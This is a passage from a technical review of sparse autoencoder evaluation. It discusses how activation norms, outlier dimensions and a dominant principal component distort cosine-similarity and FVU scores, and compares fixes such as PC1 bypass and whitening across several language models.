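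In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026) moved each activation a fixed distance, either by changing its length or by rotating it. For an activation of length 20 and a distance of 5, this means changing the length by 25 percent or rotating by about 14 degrees. Both changes give a relative squared error of 0.0625, so squared error alone doesn't show whether the length or the direction changed.

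At a distance of 5, rotation raised Pythia-410M's loss by 3.76 and rescaling raised it by 0.70. The increase from rotation was 42.9 times the increase from rescaling at a distance of 1, but only 1.4 times at a distance of 20. Rescaling did more harm to subject–verb agreement. At a distance of 5, it reduced the model's accuracy in preferring the grammatical sentence from 89.5 percent to 69.1 percent, while rotation reduced it only to 87.9 percent.

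Vardhan and Sai Teja suggest that length encodes how deeply a word sits in the structure of its sentence. They found a correlation of only 0.14 between the two, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation and is weak support for such a large effect on accuracy. The comparison also came out differently in TinyLlama, the one RMSNorm model they tested, where small changes in length raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did. This is hard to reconcile with the results of the swaps in Qwen3-8B, which also uses RMSNorm, so the type of normalization alone can't explain the difference.

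*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) supports the view that direction matters more than length. Scrambling the direction of one component of the stream disrupted the model's output far more than weakening that component did. The paper adds that this holds only if the change in length doesn't destroy the component altogether.

Naihin and Stambler's SAEs provide a more direct test of how reconstructions of the wrong length affect the model. Naihin and Stambler replaced the model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and compared its predictions with the originals, on a scale where 1 means no change. The standard SAE scored 0.985, and the others scored 0.984 or 0.985. If reconstructions 9.5 times too long had badly disrupted the model, the standard SAE should have scored lower. But each score is an average over many tokens, and the test may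 not have included the tokens with the longest activations.

### Information in the length

Length seems to carry little information about the text, at least for the three properties that Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect truthfulness, toxicity or sentiment from the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 did about as well as probes trained on the originals, while probes that received only the length were close to chance.

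Naihin and Stambler's sentiment results seem to conflict with this. On Amazon reviews, the best feature of the standard SAE was 91.5 percent accurate, compared with 88.0 percent for the SAE with an exponent per feature and 79.5 percent for the SAE whose features carry no length information. They conclude that length carries useful information about sentiment. However, the SAE with a shared exponent reached 92.4 percent, and these figures come from single training runs. Length may also help a single feature separate positive from negative reviews even if length alone doesn't predict sentiment.

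The learned exponent is another possible sign that length is useful. Naihin and Stambler emphasize that it stayed far below 1 and that no feature's exponent exceeded 0.5. But the exponents started at 0, so the shared exponent rose to 0.26 during training, and they leave testing other starting values to future work. At layer 27, the average exponent per feature was still growing with more training, from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million.

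The exponent probably rose because the decoder has to reproduce the original length. A pure cosine score is at most 1, and 80 such scores can't easily produce a vector with a length of several hundred. In an early experiment, an SAE with this score had an FVE of 0.009, and 97 percent of its features never activated. With one learned scale for all tokens, the FVE rose only to 0.449. When Naihin and Stambler measured the error after normalization, so that the original length no longer mattered, the exponent fell to about −0.4. The exponent of 0.26 therefore shows that length helps to rebuild the activation, but it is weak evidence about whether the model uses length.

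### How length affects later layers

Length also affects how far later layers can turn an activation. An update that is half as long as the original activation and at right angles to it turns a reconstruction of the right length by 27 degrees. The same update turns a reconstruction of half the right length by 45 degrees, and one that is 9.5 times too long by only 3 degrees.

Massive activations could cause a larger error. If a reconstruction in LLaMA2-7B had exactly the right direction, and so a cosine similarity of 1, but half the length, a massive activation of 2,500 would become 1,250. The late MLP that normally cancels it receives a normalized input, so it should still add about −2,500, which would leave −1,250 in a coordinate that should end up near zero.

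Activation length can matter in steering, which pushes a model's output towards a concept by changing its activations as it writes. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a chosen cosine similarity with a concept direction, then varied their length. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, a strong intervention, making the activations 20 percent longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping the original length, while the measures of the concept changed by no more than about 2.5 points.

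One suggestion is that a longer vector has more room for information other than the concept. One possible reason is the arithmetic of the residual stream. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, the part of the activation at right angles to the concept is 71 percent as long as the original activation. Lengthening the whole vector by 20 percent raises this to 86 percent of the original length. Updates from later layers depend on the vector's direction, so they start out about the same size, which makes it harder for them to overwrite the model's other information.

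According to McClendon and colleagues, an activation's length matters little in the forward pass but has a larger effect in the backward pass, because normalization shrinks the gradients of long vectors. If a reconstruction is twice as long as the activation it replaces, the gradient through the next normalization step is about half what it should be. Methods that use gradients to estimate how much a feature matters could therefore give wrong answers even when the reconstruction's direction is perfect.

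## When a high cosine similarity says little

Cosine similarity ignores length, but it can still be misleading for activations with extreme norms. A coordinate with a very large value dominates a vector's direction as well as its length, so two vectors that share such a coordinate have a high cosine similarity even if they have nothing else in common.

Suppose two vectors both have the value 50 in one coordinate. The rest of each vector has length 1, and the two remainders are unrelated (orthogonal). The dot product is 50² = 2,500 and both squared lengths are 2,501, so the cosine similarity is 2,500/2,501 = 0.9996. Even with a shared value of 3, the cosine similarity is 9/10 = 0.9.

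If the shared value is $m$ and the remainders have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, then

$$\cos = \frac{m^2 + \rho}{m^2 + 1}.$$

At $m = 50$, the score is 0.9992 if the remainders point in opposite directions and 1 if they are identical, so the other coordinates can change the score by only about 0.0008.

Large coordinates can also push the score down. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, prove that the cosine similarity of two vectors approaches 1 as a value they share in the same coordinate grows, but approaches 0 if the large values are in different coordinates. Leaving the value out lowers the score almost as much. If the rest of the vector has norm 1 and a reconstruction copies it perfectly but has 0 where the original has 50, the cosine similarity is 0.02.

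### Rogue dimensions

The primary evidence that this happens in real models comes from the study of rogue dimensions by Timkey and van Schijndel. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could measure how much each coordinate contributes:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table shows one late layer of each model and, for comparison, Word2Vec, an older method that stores one fixed vector per word.

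| Model | Layer | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | None | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |

Cosine similarity can still be useful when its average is high, because a large constant coordinate raises every score by about the same amount and the other coordinates still determine which pairs score highest. But Timkey and van Schijndel found layers where cosine similarity in effect measured only one to three coordinates. They deleted the top coordinates and measured how much of the variation in the original scores the new scores explained. In the last layer of GPT-2, this was 82 percent with one coordinate deleted and 23 percent with three deleted. With a single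 coordinate deleted, the new scores explained only 3 percent in the last layer of XLNet and 5 percent in layer 11 of BERT.

The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were often unimportant to the model. Zeroing them in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predictions, although the gap between their effect on cosine similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Zeroing massive activations in LLaMA2 did great damage, but the results are compatible because that experiment changed an early layer, and many later attention layers still depended on the values.

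*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) found the same problem in some newer models. It compared cosine similarity with 18 other measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, and scored each measure by its rank correlation with labels for how closely two sentences match. In the nine models where one coordinate held more than 1 percent of the variance, the best alternative beat cosine similarity by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.001 in the other ten. The measures that did better use the rank order of the coordinates' values or their absolute differences, so one huge value affects them much less.

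In GPT-2, the most extreme case, one coordinate held 41 percent of the variance, and the average cosine similarity between random sentences was 0.996. These tests compare sentences with each other, so they don't show how much outliers inflate reconstruction scores.

In other models, the largest coordinate holds less of the variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a share of about 9 percent on average, ranging from 1 to 17 percent depending on the model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the final activations of different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models but about 0.8 in Pythia. A reconstruction score of 0.8 would therefore be well above chance in Llama, but in Pythia an activation from an unrelated prompt would score about as high.

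### What one stored vector can score

The simplest way to exploit a shared direction is to return the same vector for every token. If $c$ is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of activations, the best constant vector has an average cosine similarity of $\sqrt{c}$ with them. This is because, if we rescale every activation to length 1 and take the average, that average has squared length $c$, and its mean cosine similarity with the activations equals its length. For Pythia, where $c$ is 0.8, the best constant vector would score about 0.89. In the example with a shared value of 3, it would score 0.95.

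This constant answer works best on tokens with massive activations, since the MLP that writes those values pushes nearly all of them in the same direction. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) collected every activation with a norm above 500 from all layers of LLaMA2-7B on 1,000 rows of Wikipedia text. The average angle between two of them was 3.1 degrees, regardless of text, layer or position. One stored vector would therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with all of them.

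The pattern holds in other language models. Shi and colleagues found that the first token of Qwen3-4B keeps nearly the same direction across different inputs, which can't come from a shared first token because the model adds no start marker. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between tokens in first position, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 between tokens elsewhere.

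Outliers in image models also resemble one another, though less closely in the one case that Kim and colleagues measured. In the image model SigLIP-B/16, outlier tokens from different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, and ordinary tokens 0.26. A constant vector would score about 0.94 on the outliers and 0.51 on the ordinary tokens. (These vectors come from inside an MLP, so the figures for the residual stream may differ.)

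*Beyond Semantics* evaluates SAEs on 12 image models, and its results show how high the scores on outliers can be. The table lists scores for all patches and for outlier patches, whose norms are above a cutoff chosen for each model.

| Model | Cosine, all | Cosine, outliers | FVU, all | FVU, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.923 | 0.998 | 0.099 | 0.021 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.873 | 0.999 | 0.176 | 0.042 |
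| CLIP-L/14-336px | 0.913 | 0.999 | 0.115 | 0.028 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.911 | 0.999 | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.917 | 0.999 | 0.115 | 0.001 |
| DINOv2-G | 0.912 | 0.999 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| DeiT3-S | 0.941 | 0.956 | 0.123 | 0.081 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.900 | 0.940 | 0.215 | 0.101 |
| DeiT3-L | 0.930 | 0.953 | 0.170 | 0.096 |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.948 | 0.999 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| SigLIP2-L | 0.925 | 0.999 | 0.042 | 0.001 |
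| SigLIP2-G | 0.918 | 0.999 | 0.116 | 0.001 |

In nine of the 12 models, the outliers' reconstructions have a cosine similarity of 0.998 or 0.999. The comparison has no constant-vector baseline, though, so it doesn't show what a single stored vector would score. DeiT3 is an exception, scoring only 0.94 to 0.96 on outliers. Either its outliers vary more or its SAEs reconstruct them less well.

Models with the same cosine similarity can also differ widely in FVU. CLIP-L/14 and DINOv2-B both have a cosine similarity of 0.999 on outliers, but their FVUs are 0.042 and 0.001. When a reconstruction has the right length, a cosine similarity of 0.999 means an error of about 0.2 percent of the squared norm. CLIP-L/14's larger FVU must therefore come from reconstructions of the wrong length or from a small denominator, since FVU subtracts the mean before computing the denominator.

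Massive activations distort the average cosine similarity over all tokens less than they distort pooled FVU. If one token in 128 scores 1 instead of 0.9, the average rises by less than 0.001. An outlier dimension is a bigger problem because it affects every token's score.

### Correcting for the shared part

There are several ways to remove the influence of a shared direction, and each assumes something about how the large values are distributed.

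The simplest is to subtract the mean activation from both vectors before comparing them:

$$\cos(x - \bar{x},\ \hat{x} - \bar{x}).$$

The centred cosine corrects for large values only if they are about the same on every token. If the coordinate in the example is always 50, subtracting the mean removes it and the score becomes 0, which is correct for unrelated remainders. If it is 50 on only one token in 128, its mean is 0.39, so the two vectors still share a value of 49.6 on that token and the score is 0.9996.

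Standardizing goes further and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over many tokens:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Standardizing each coordinate makes sense only if every coordinate deserves equal weight, because it also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise. (Coordinates that never vary must be left out, because their standard deviation is 0.) A value that appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens, with 0 on the rest, becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ whatever its original size. For one token in 128, that is 11.3. If the example has 4,096 coordinates and the others have typical values, the score falls to 127/(127 + 4,095) = 0.03. For one token in 2,048, the score is 0.33, so very rare outliers still inflate it.

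Timkey and van Schijndel tested both methods by comparing the cosine similarity of word vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. Standardizing worked best and improved on the original vectors in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean helped in most layers but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary too much from token to token.

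A third correction deletes the dominant direction. If $v_1$ is PC1 as a vector of length 1, the projection

$$P_\perp = I - v_1 v_1^{\top}$$

removes the part of a vector that lies along it, and the score is the cosine similarity of $P_\perp(x - \bar{x})$ and $P_\perp(\hat{x} - \bar{x})$. In the example with 50 on one token in 128, PC1 is almost exactly the shared coordinate, so the score becomes 0. One direction is often enough even when a model has several massive coordinates, because they tend to grow in fixed proportions.

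Leaving out PC1 assumes that it contains nothing worth measuring. Parupudi found that deleting the top ten principal directions raised the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and the labels from 0.324 to 0.417 in the nine lopsided models. It lowered the correlation by 0.014 in the other ten models, where those directions held useful information. Deleting ten random directions in the lopsided models had little effect.

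Removing PC1 can change a comparison a lot. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts and paired each of the 50 most important features in one SAE with its closest match in another. After they removed PC1 from both directions, the pairs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.165.

The fourth correction leaves the vectors alone and adjusts the score. Let the floor be the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and the activations of other tokens. Then

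$$s = \frac{\cos - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}},$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. A tool that always returns the same vector scores 0, because its answer fits other tokens as well as the right one. If every token in the example has the 50, the floor is 2,500/2,501 and $s$ equals $\rho$ exactly, so the correction recovers the similarity of the remainders. But 1 minus the floor is then only 0.0004, and a rounding error of 0.0001 in the original score changes $s$ by 0.25.

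The floor is valid only if all pairs of tokens share about the same amount. When only one token in 128 has the value of 50, nearly all mismatched pairs are unrelated, so the floor is about 0 and the outlier's score stays at 0.9996. The floor for an outlier therefore has to be computed from other outliers.

| Correction in the worked example | 50 on every token | 50 on one token in 128 |
|---|---|---|
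| None | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| Subtract the mean | 0 | 0.9996 |
| Standardize | 0 | 0.03 |
| Subtract the mean and remove PC1 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor from random tokens | 0 | 0.9996 |
| Floor from other tokens with the 50 | 0 | 0 |

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) applied both centring and the floor to the cosine score of a public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The NLA scored 0.84. Mismatched pairs averaged −0.001 after centring, so the floor made almost no difference. The check used only tokens from position 50 onwards, which excludes the outliers at the start of a text.

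Mismatched pairs also show how much scores vary by chance. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for cases where one layer of a Llama model adds an update that partly cancels the previous layer's. Updates to different tokens had an average cosine similarity of −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice that of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The cutoff of −0.1 for counting a cancellation is therefore about three standard deviations from the mismatched average, rather than the six that random directions would suggest.

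The mismatched pairs must be unrelated, however. In a control for another test, Dingeto paired each activation with the next one in the dataset and got 0.163, where chance should give about 0. Neighbouring entries often came from the same document, and pairing entries half the dataset apart brought the score back to chance. A floor based on neighbours would be too high and make a good reconstruction look worse than it is.

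## What outliers do to sparse autoencoders and their scores

Removing PC1 before scoring works for FVU as well as for cosine similarity. Delisle and Tan, whose SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, split FVU into the part along PC1 and the part along all other directions. They also found that massive activations change which features an SAE learns. In the worst-affected models, the features that seem most important result mostly from the SAE's random initialization.

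### Splitting FVU along PC1

The reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ is the sum of a piece along PC1's unit vector $v_1$ and a piece at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem its squared length is the sum of the two squared lengths. An activation's squared distance from the mean splits in the same way. If PC1 holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}.$$

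$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}}$ is the error along $v_1$ divided by the variance along $v_1$, and the content FVU is the same ratio for all other directions. An SAE trained on massive activations usually rebuilds PC1 almost exactly, because even a small relative error there would be a huge squared error. Dropping that term gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}.$$

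In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890, so the SAEs' FVU of 0.00037 corresponds to a content FVU of 0.33. Reconstructing PC1 exactly and returning the mean in every other direction would explain 99.89 percent of the variance. The SAEs, with 64 active features, explain less than 0.1 percentage points more.

The table shows the same calculation for nine models. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layer of each model, using Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The approximation was within 0.2 percent of the measured ratio for every model.

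| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891 |
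| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B have the best total score and the worst content score. Those for Gemma-2-9B have the worst total score, but their content score is near the middle.

Content FVU also depends much less on passage length than total FVU does. Delisle and Tan scored one published SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens. Total FVU rose from 2.4 to 6.3 to 11.9 percent as outliers became a smaller share of the tokens, while content FVU fell only from 19.4 to 18.9 to 17.8 percent.

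Outliers still have some influence after PC1 is removed. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the highest-norm 1.9 percent of tokens had about 18 times the squared error outside PC1 of ordinary tokens, so they account for roughly a quarter of this content error. Measured only on tokens below a norm cutoff, content FVU was 28 percent instead of 32.

With the outliers removed, total FVU on those shorter tokens was 1.4 percent, still 20 times lower than content FVU. This is probably because the outliers shift the baseline by pulling the mean along PC1. If 1.9 percent of tokens are outliers, that shift alone would produce a ratio of about 18. The same estimate for GPT-2 gives 1.44, which matches the measured ratio.

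### Many ways to rebuild one direction

PC1 is a single direction, so one feature pointing along it could reconstruct it. TopK training doesn't require this, because it limits the number of active features but doesn't penalize large activations.

Suppose an activation is $a v_1$ and $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v_1$. Take two features of length 1,

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v_1 - \sin\theta\, u,$$

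and give each an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$. The $u$ parts cancel and the sum is exactly $a v_1$. Another SAE could use a different direction $u'$ and an equally good pair. The cosine similarity between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other is $\cos^2\theta$, or 0.25 if $\theta$ is 60 degrees. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs rebuild an isolated direction perfectly, and that the features of two such SAEs can be as dissimilar as one likes.

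They use "tiles" to mean the features that jointly rebuild PC1. To find tiles, they measured each feature's alignment with PC1, the squared cosine between the two directions. Each of their ten models had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1 percent of the features that ever activated. Tiles almost never recurred in SAEs trained from a different random start. Between 0 and 2.6 percent of them matched a feature in another such SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, while features with almost no alignment with PC1 recurred at the normal rate for their dictionary. Doubling the number of features in a GPT-2 SAE left the number of tiles almost unchanged, at 64.

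### Why the top of the ranking fails to recur

Researchers often rank features by ablation, which means setting one feature to zero in the reconstruction and measuring how much the model's loss rises. Tiles do badly out of this test, or rather too well. In the two-feature example, deleting one tile removes part of PC1 and also leaves the other tile's $u$ part with nothing to cancel it. The squared error is

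$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta}.$$

At an alignment of 0.01, $\cos\theta$ is 0.1 and removing one tile gives an error of $25a^2$. Removing both tiles removes PC1 entirely and gives an error of only $a^2$.

Real SAEs behave similarly. For the 50 most important features in each SAE, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of the feature's contribution that lies outside PC1. This reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the total loss increase in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 71 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. A high importance score for one of these features therefore mostly reflects a broken cancellation and is weak evidence about any concept the feature might represent.

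In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Among the top 150 to 300 features, matches are roughly as common as among random features, or more common. But researchers look at the highest-ranked features when they trace a model's circuits or search for features to edit.

Some of this low recurrence comes from setting features to zero. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each active feature's value with another from that feature's normal range. This raised the share of top features that recurred in GPT-2 from 5.5 to 83 percent. The share reached 96.5 percent in Llama-3.1-8B but only 27.5 percent in Pythia-1.4B. In GPT-2, leaving the first token out of the loss when ranking features was also enough to raise the share from 5.5 to 70 percent in a separate set of ten runs.

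The two Gemma models do not show the effect. Their top 50 features recurred at 87 and 92 percent, compared with 58 percent for their full dictionaries. PC1 explains less of the variance in these models, and much of its share comes from the start marker. Without the marker, PC1 explained only 9 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B. The middle cases are less clear. The recurrence rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 39.5 percent in one ranking and 56 percent in another that used different text and fewer candidate features.

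The results also vary by layer. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component holds 93 percent of the variance, and 8 percent of the top features recurred. At the final layer, it holds only 11 percent, and 96 percent of the top features recurred.

### A price on large activations

A feature that points only partly along PC1 needs a larger activation to produce the same component along PC1. In the two-feature example the activations add up to $a/\cos\theta$, which is $2a$ at 60 degrees and $10a$ at an alignment of 0.01, while a perfectly aligned feature needs $a$. Adding a penalty of $\beta$ times the sum of the activations to the training loss should therefore favour aligned features.

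With five GPT-2 SAEs at each setting, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.3 increased the share of top features that recurred from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. The average number of active features fell only from 64 to 63.5, and content FVU stayed at 13.9 percent.

The penalty did not reduce PC1 to a single feature, though. The number of partly aligned features rose from about 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, and they still made up 73 percent of the top 50. However, 72 percent of them now recurred across runs, up from 3 percent. The penalty seems to make different runs converge on the same solution, but a less tidy one than the simple argument predicts.

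The penalty also needs tuning. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with different training settings, a penalty of 0.3 left almost no features active. In Pythia-1.4B, a penalty of 0.1 worked well, but a penalty of 10 cut the number of active features to about 8 and raised content FVU to 54 percent.

SAEs with the older L1 penalty already have this drawback. Their top features recurred at rates of 95 to 100 percent in all eight models tested, including Gemma. BatchTopK SAEs had the same problem as TopK SAEs, as did JumpReLU SAEs, which use a learned or scheduled activation threshold for each feature. Rates for gated SAEs ranged from 11 percent in GPT-2 to 99 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Many researchers moved away from the L1 penalty because it shrinks reconstructions, so the newer designs seem to have fixed that problem and exposed another.

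A simpler method is to initialize one feature along PC1. In GPT-2, this cut the median number of tiles from 65 to 1 and raised the sharing rate from 5.5 to 68 percent, but content FVU worsened from 14.9 to 16.5 percent.

### Training without PC1

Delisle and Tan recommend a fix called bypass. They subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the original component back to the reconstruction before returning it to the model.

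The PC1 component has to be added back, because replacing it with its average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's loss from 2.58 to 8.44. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, replacing it with the average for the token's position left the loss almost unchanged, so in those models the component holds little that the model needs other than the token's position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss was still 4.44 with the position average.

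For an existing SAE, they propose a simpler repair that leaves the SAE unchanged and drops every feature with an alignment of 0.01 or more from the importance ranking. This removes between 0.7 and 3.9 percent of the features. The table shows how often features recurred, in percent.

| Model | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned features excluded | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
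| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Excluding aligned features works about as well as bypass on this measure and needs no extra training, but unlike bypass, it can't improve the reconstruction. Bypass lowered content FVU by 34 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 percent in the other models. Replacing Qwen-2.5-7B's activations with bypass reconstructions did 44 percent less damage to its predictions than replacing them with a standard SAE's. In the other models, the damage was 1 to 11 percent smaller.

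The gain probably arises because features no longer have to reconstruct PC1. On high-norm tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of a standard SAE's 64 active features had directions partly aligned with PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 27 did even on ordinary tokens, which fits with this model gaining the most.

Bypass needs a new SAE and one extra number per token. When Delisle and Tan limited it to 63 features to keep the total at 64, it retained 99 percent of its advantage in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68 to 80 percent in three other models. The PC1 component has no label, so someone reading a bypass SAE's active features won't see it, even though Qwen-2.5-7B depends on it heavily. Because bypass copies PC1 exactly, total FVU overstates its quality even more than it does a standard SAE's, so only its content FVU is worth comparing.

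Bypass made no real difference to how often features across the whole dictionary recurred. With or without it, 44 to 68 percent of them recurred, depending on the model.

### Whitening

Whitening deals with every dominant direction at once by rotating the activations onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation, so that all directions have the same variance. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whitened activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, trained SAEs on them, and reversed the transformation before measuring the error.

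The accuracy of the best single feature on classification tasks rose from about 0.755 to 0.81 for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. Scores on two other tests, removing a spurious correlation and disrupting one class without affecting others, improved a lot for ReLU SAEs but not significantly for TopK SAEs. Explained variance fell by about 5 percent for both types, from 0.837 to 0.794 for TopK. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that treating all directions equally may use up features on noise.

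Delisle and Tan tried whitening on Qwen-2.5-7B, adding a small constant to each variance to avoid dividing by values near zero. Whitening cut content error by 39 percent, compared with 38 percent for bypass with the same number of coefficients, but multiplied total error by 2.4. Total FVU was still only 0.1 percent, and the model's predictions with the whitened SAE were nearly as good as with bypass.

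The two methods may do almost the same thing here. The added constant was one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance, far more than the variance of a typical other direction in this model. Whitening therefore shrank PC1 and left the other directions close to their original proportions. In the other three models tested, whitening barely changed content FVU, and in Gemma-2-2B it was slightly worse than a standard SAE.

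Rescaling each token to length 1 before training did not help in the original space either. The content FVU of GPT-2 SAEs went from 13.7 to 13.8 percent. GPT-2 SAEs trained only on tokens below a norm cutoff reconstructed those tokens well, but their total FVU on all tokens was 3.5, worse than predicting the mean for every token.

### Are the repaired features more useful?

Features that recur across training runs could still be hard to understand or useless for changing the model's behaviour. The evidence on this is mixed.

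To test interpretability, Delisle and Tan had one language model describe a feature from example texts and another predict, from the description alone, where the feature would be active in new texts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 100 most important features, bypass raised the score in GPT-2, the three larger Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B. In Pythia-1.4B it rose from 0.55 to 0.73, or from 0.67 to 0.74 when the two language models swapped roles. In a harder test, where the negative examples came from texts that activate a similar feature, the gain disappeared for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B under one of the two role assignments.

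Bypass lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the score also fell in Gemma-2-2B. One possible reason in Llama's case is that its tiles are active almost exclusively on the start marker. That pattern is easy to describe and predict, so a feature can score well on this test without revealing anything interesting about the text.

Probing classifiers that used 20 features to label a text's sentiment, topic or emotion performed almost equally well with standard and bypass SAEs, with an average difference of at most 1 percentage point. The classifiers choose features by how well they match the labels, so a bad importance ranking doesn't affect the choice.

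Steering depends directly on the ranking, because Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50. They copied those features' values from one sentence to another, trying to make the model switch between "is" and "are". Success also required that copying the values changed nothing when the two sentences differed only in a noun other than the subject.

| Model | Standard top 50 | Aligned features excluded | Bypass |
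|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The standard ranking was useless in four of the five models, and the repairs helped in three of those. Even with the repairs, success rates were low outside Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. Doubling the size of the edit raised the success rate in GPT-2 to about 50 percent with either repair, but it stayed at 0 with the standard ranking. On a second task, identifying who receives something in a sentence, excluding aligned features raised the success rate in GPT-2 from 0.4 to 12 percent, but the rate was below 4 percent in every other model with every ranking.

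### Published dictionaries

Most researchers use published SAEs, so it matters whether those have the same problem. Delisle and Tan scored several sets on 128-token Wikipedia passages. The typical ratio of content FVU to total FVU was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. The ratio can be higher for individual layers, such as 1.56 for Gemma Scope's SAEs for the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B.

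*Qwen-Scope* had a ratio of about 99, but its developers had removed extremely long activations from the training data without publishing the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried to recreate the filter and got these results for the SAEs with 50 active features on Qwen3-8B. The filtered columns leave out tokens whose activations are more than five times as long as the median.

| Layer | Total FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, filtered | Content FVU, filtered |
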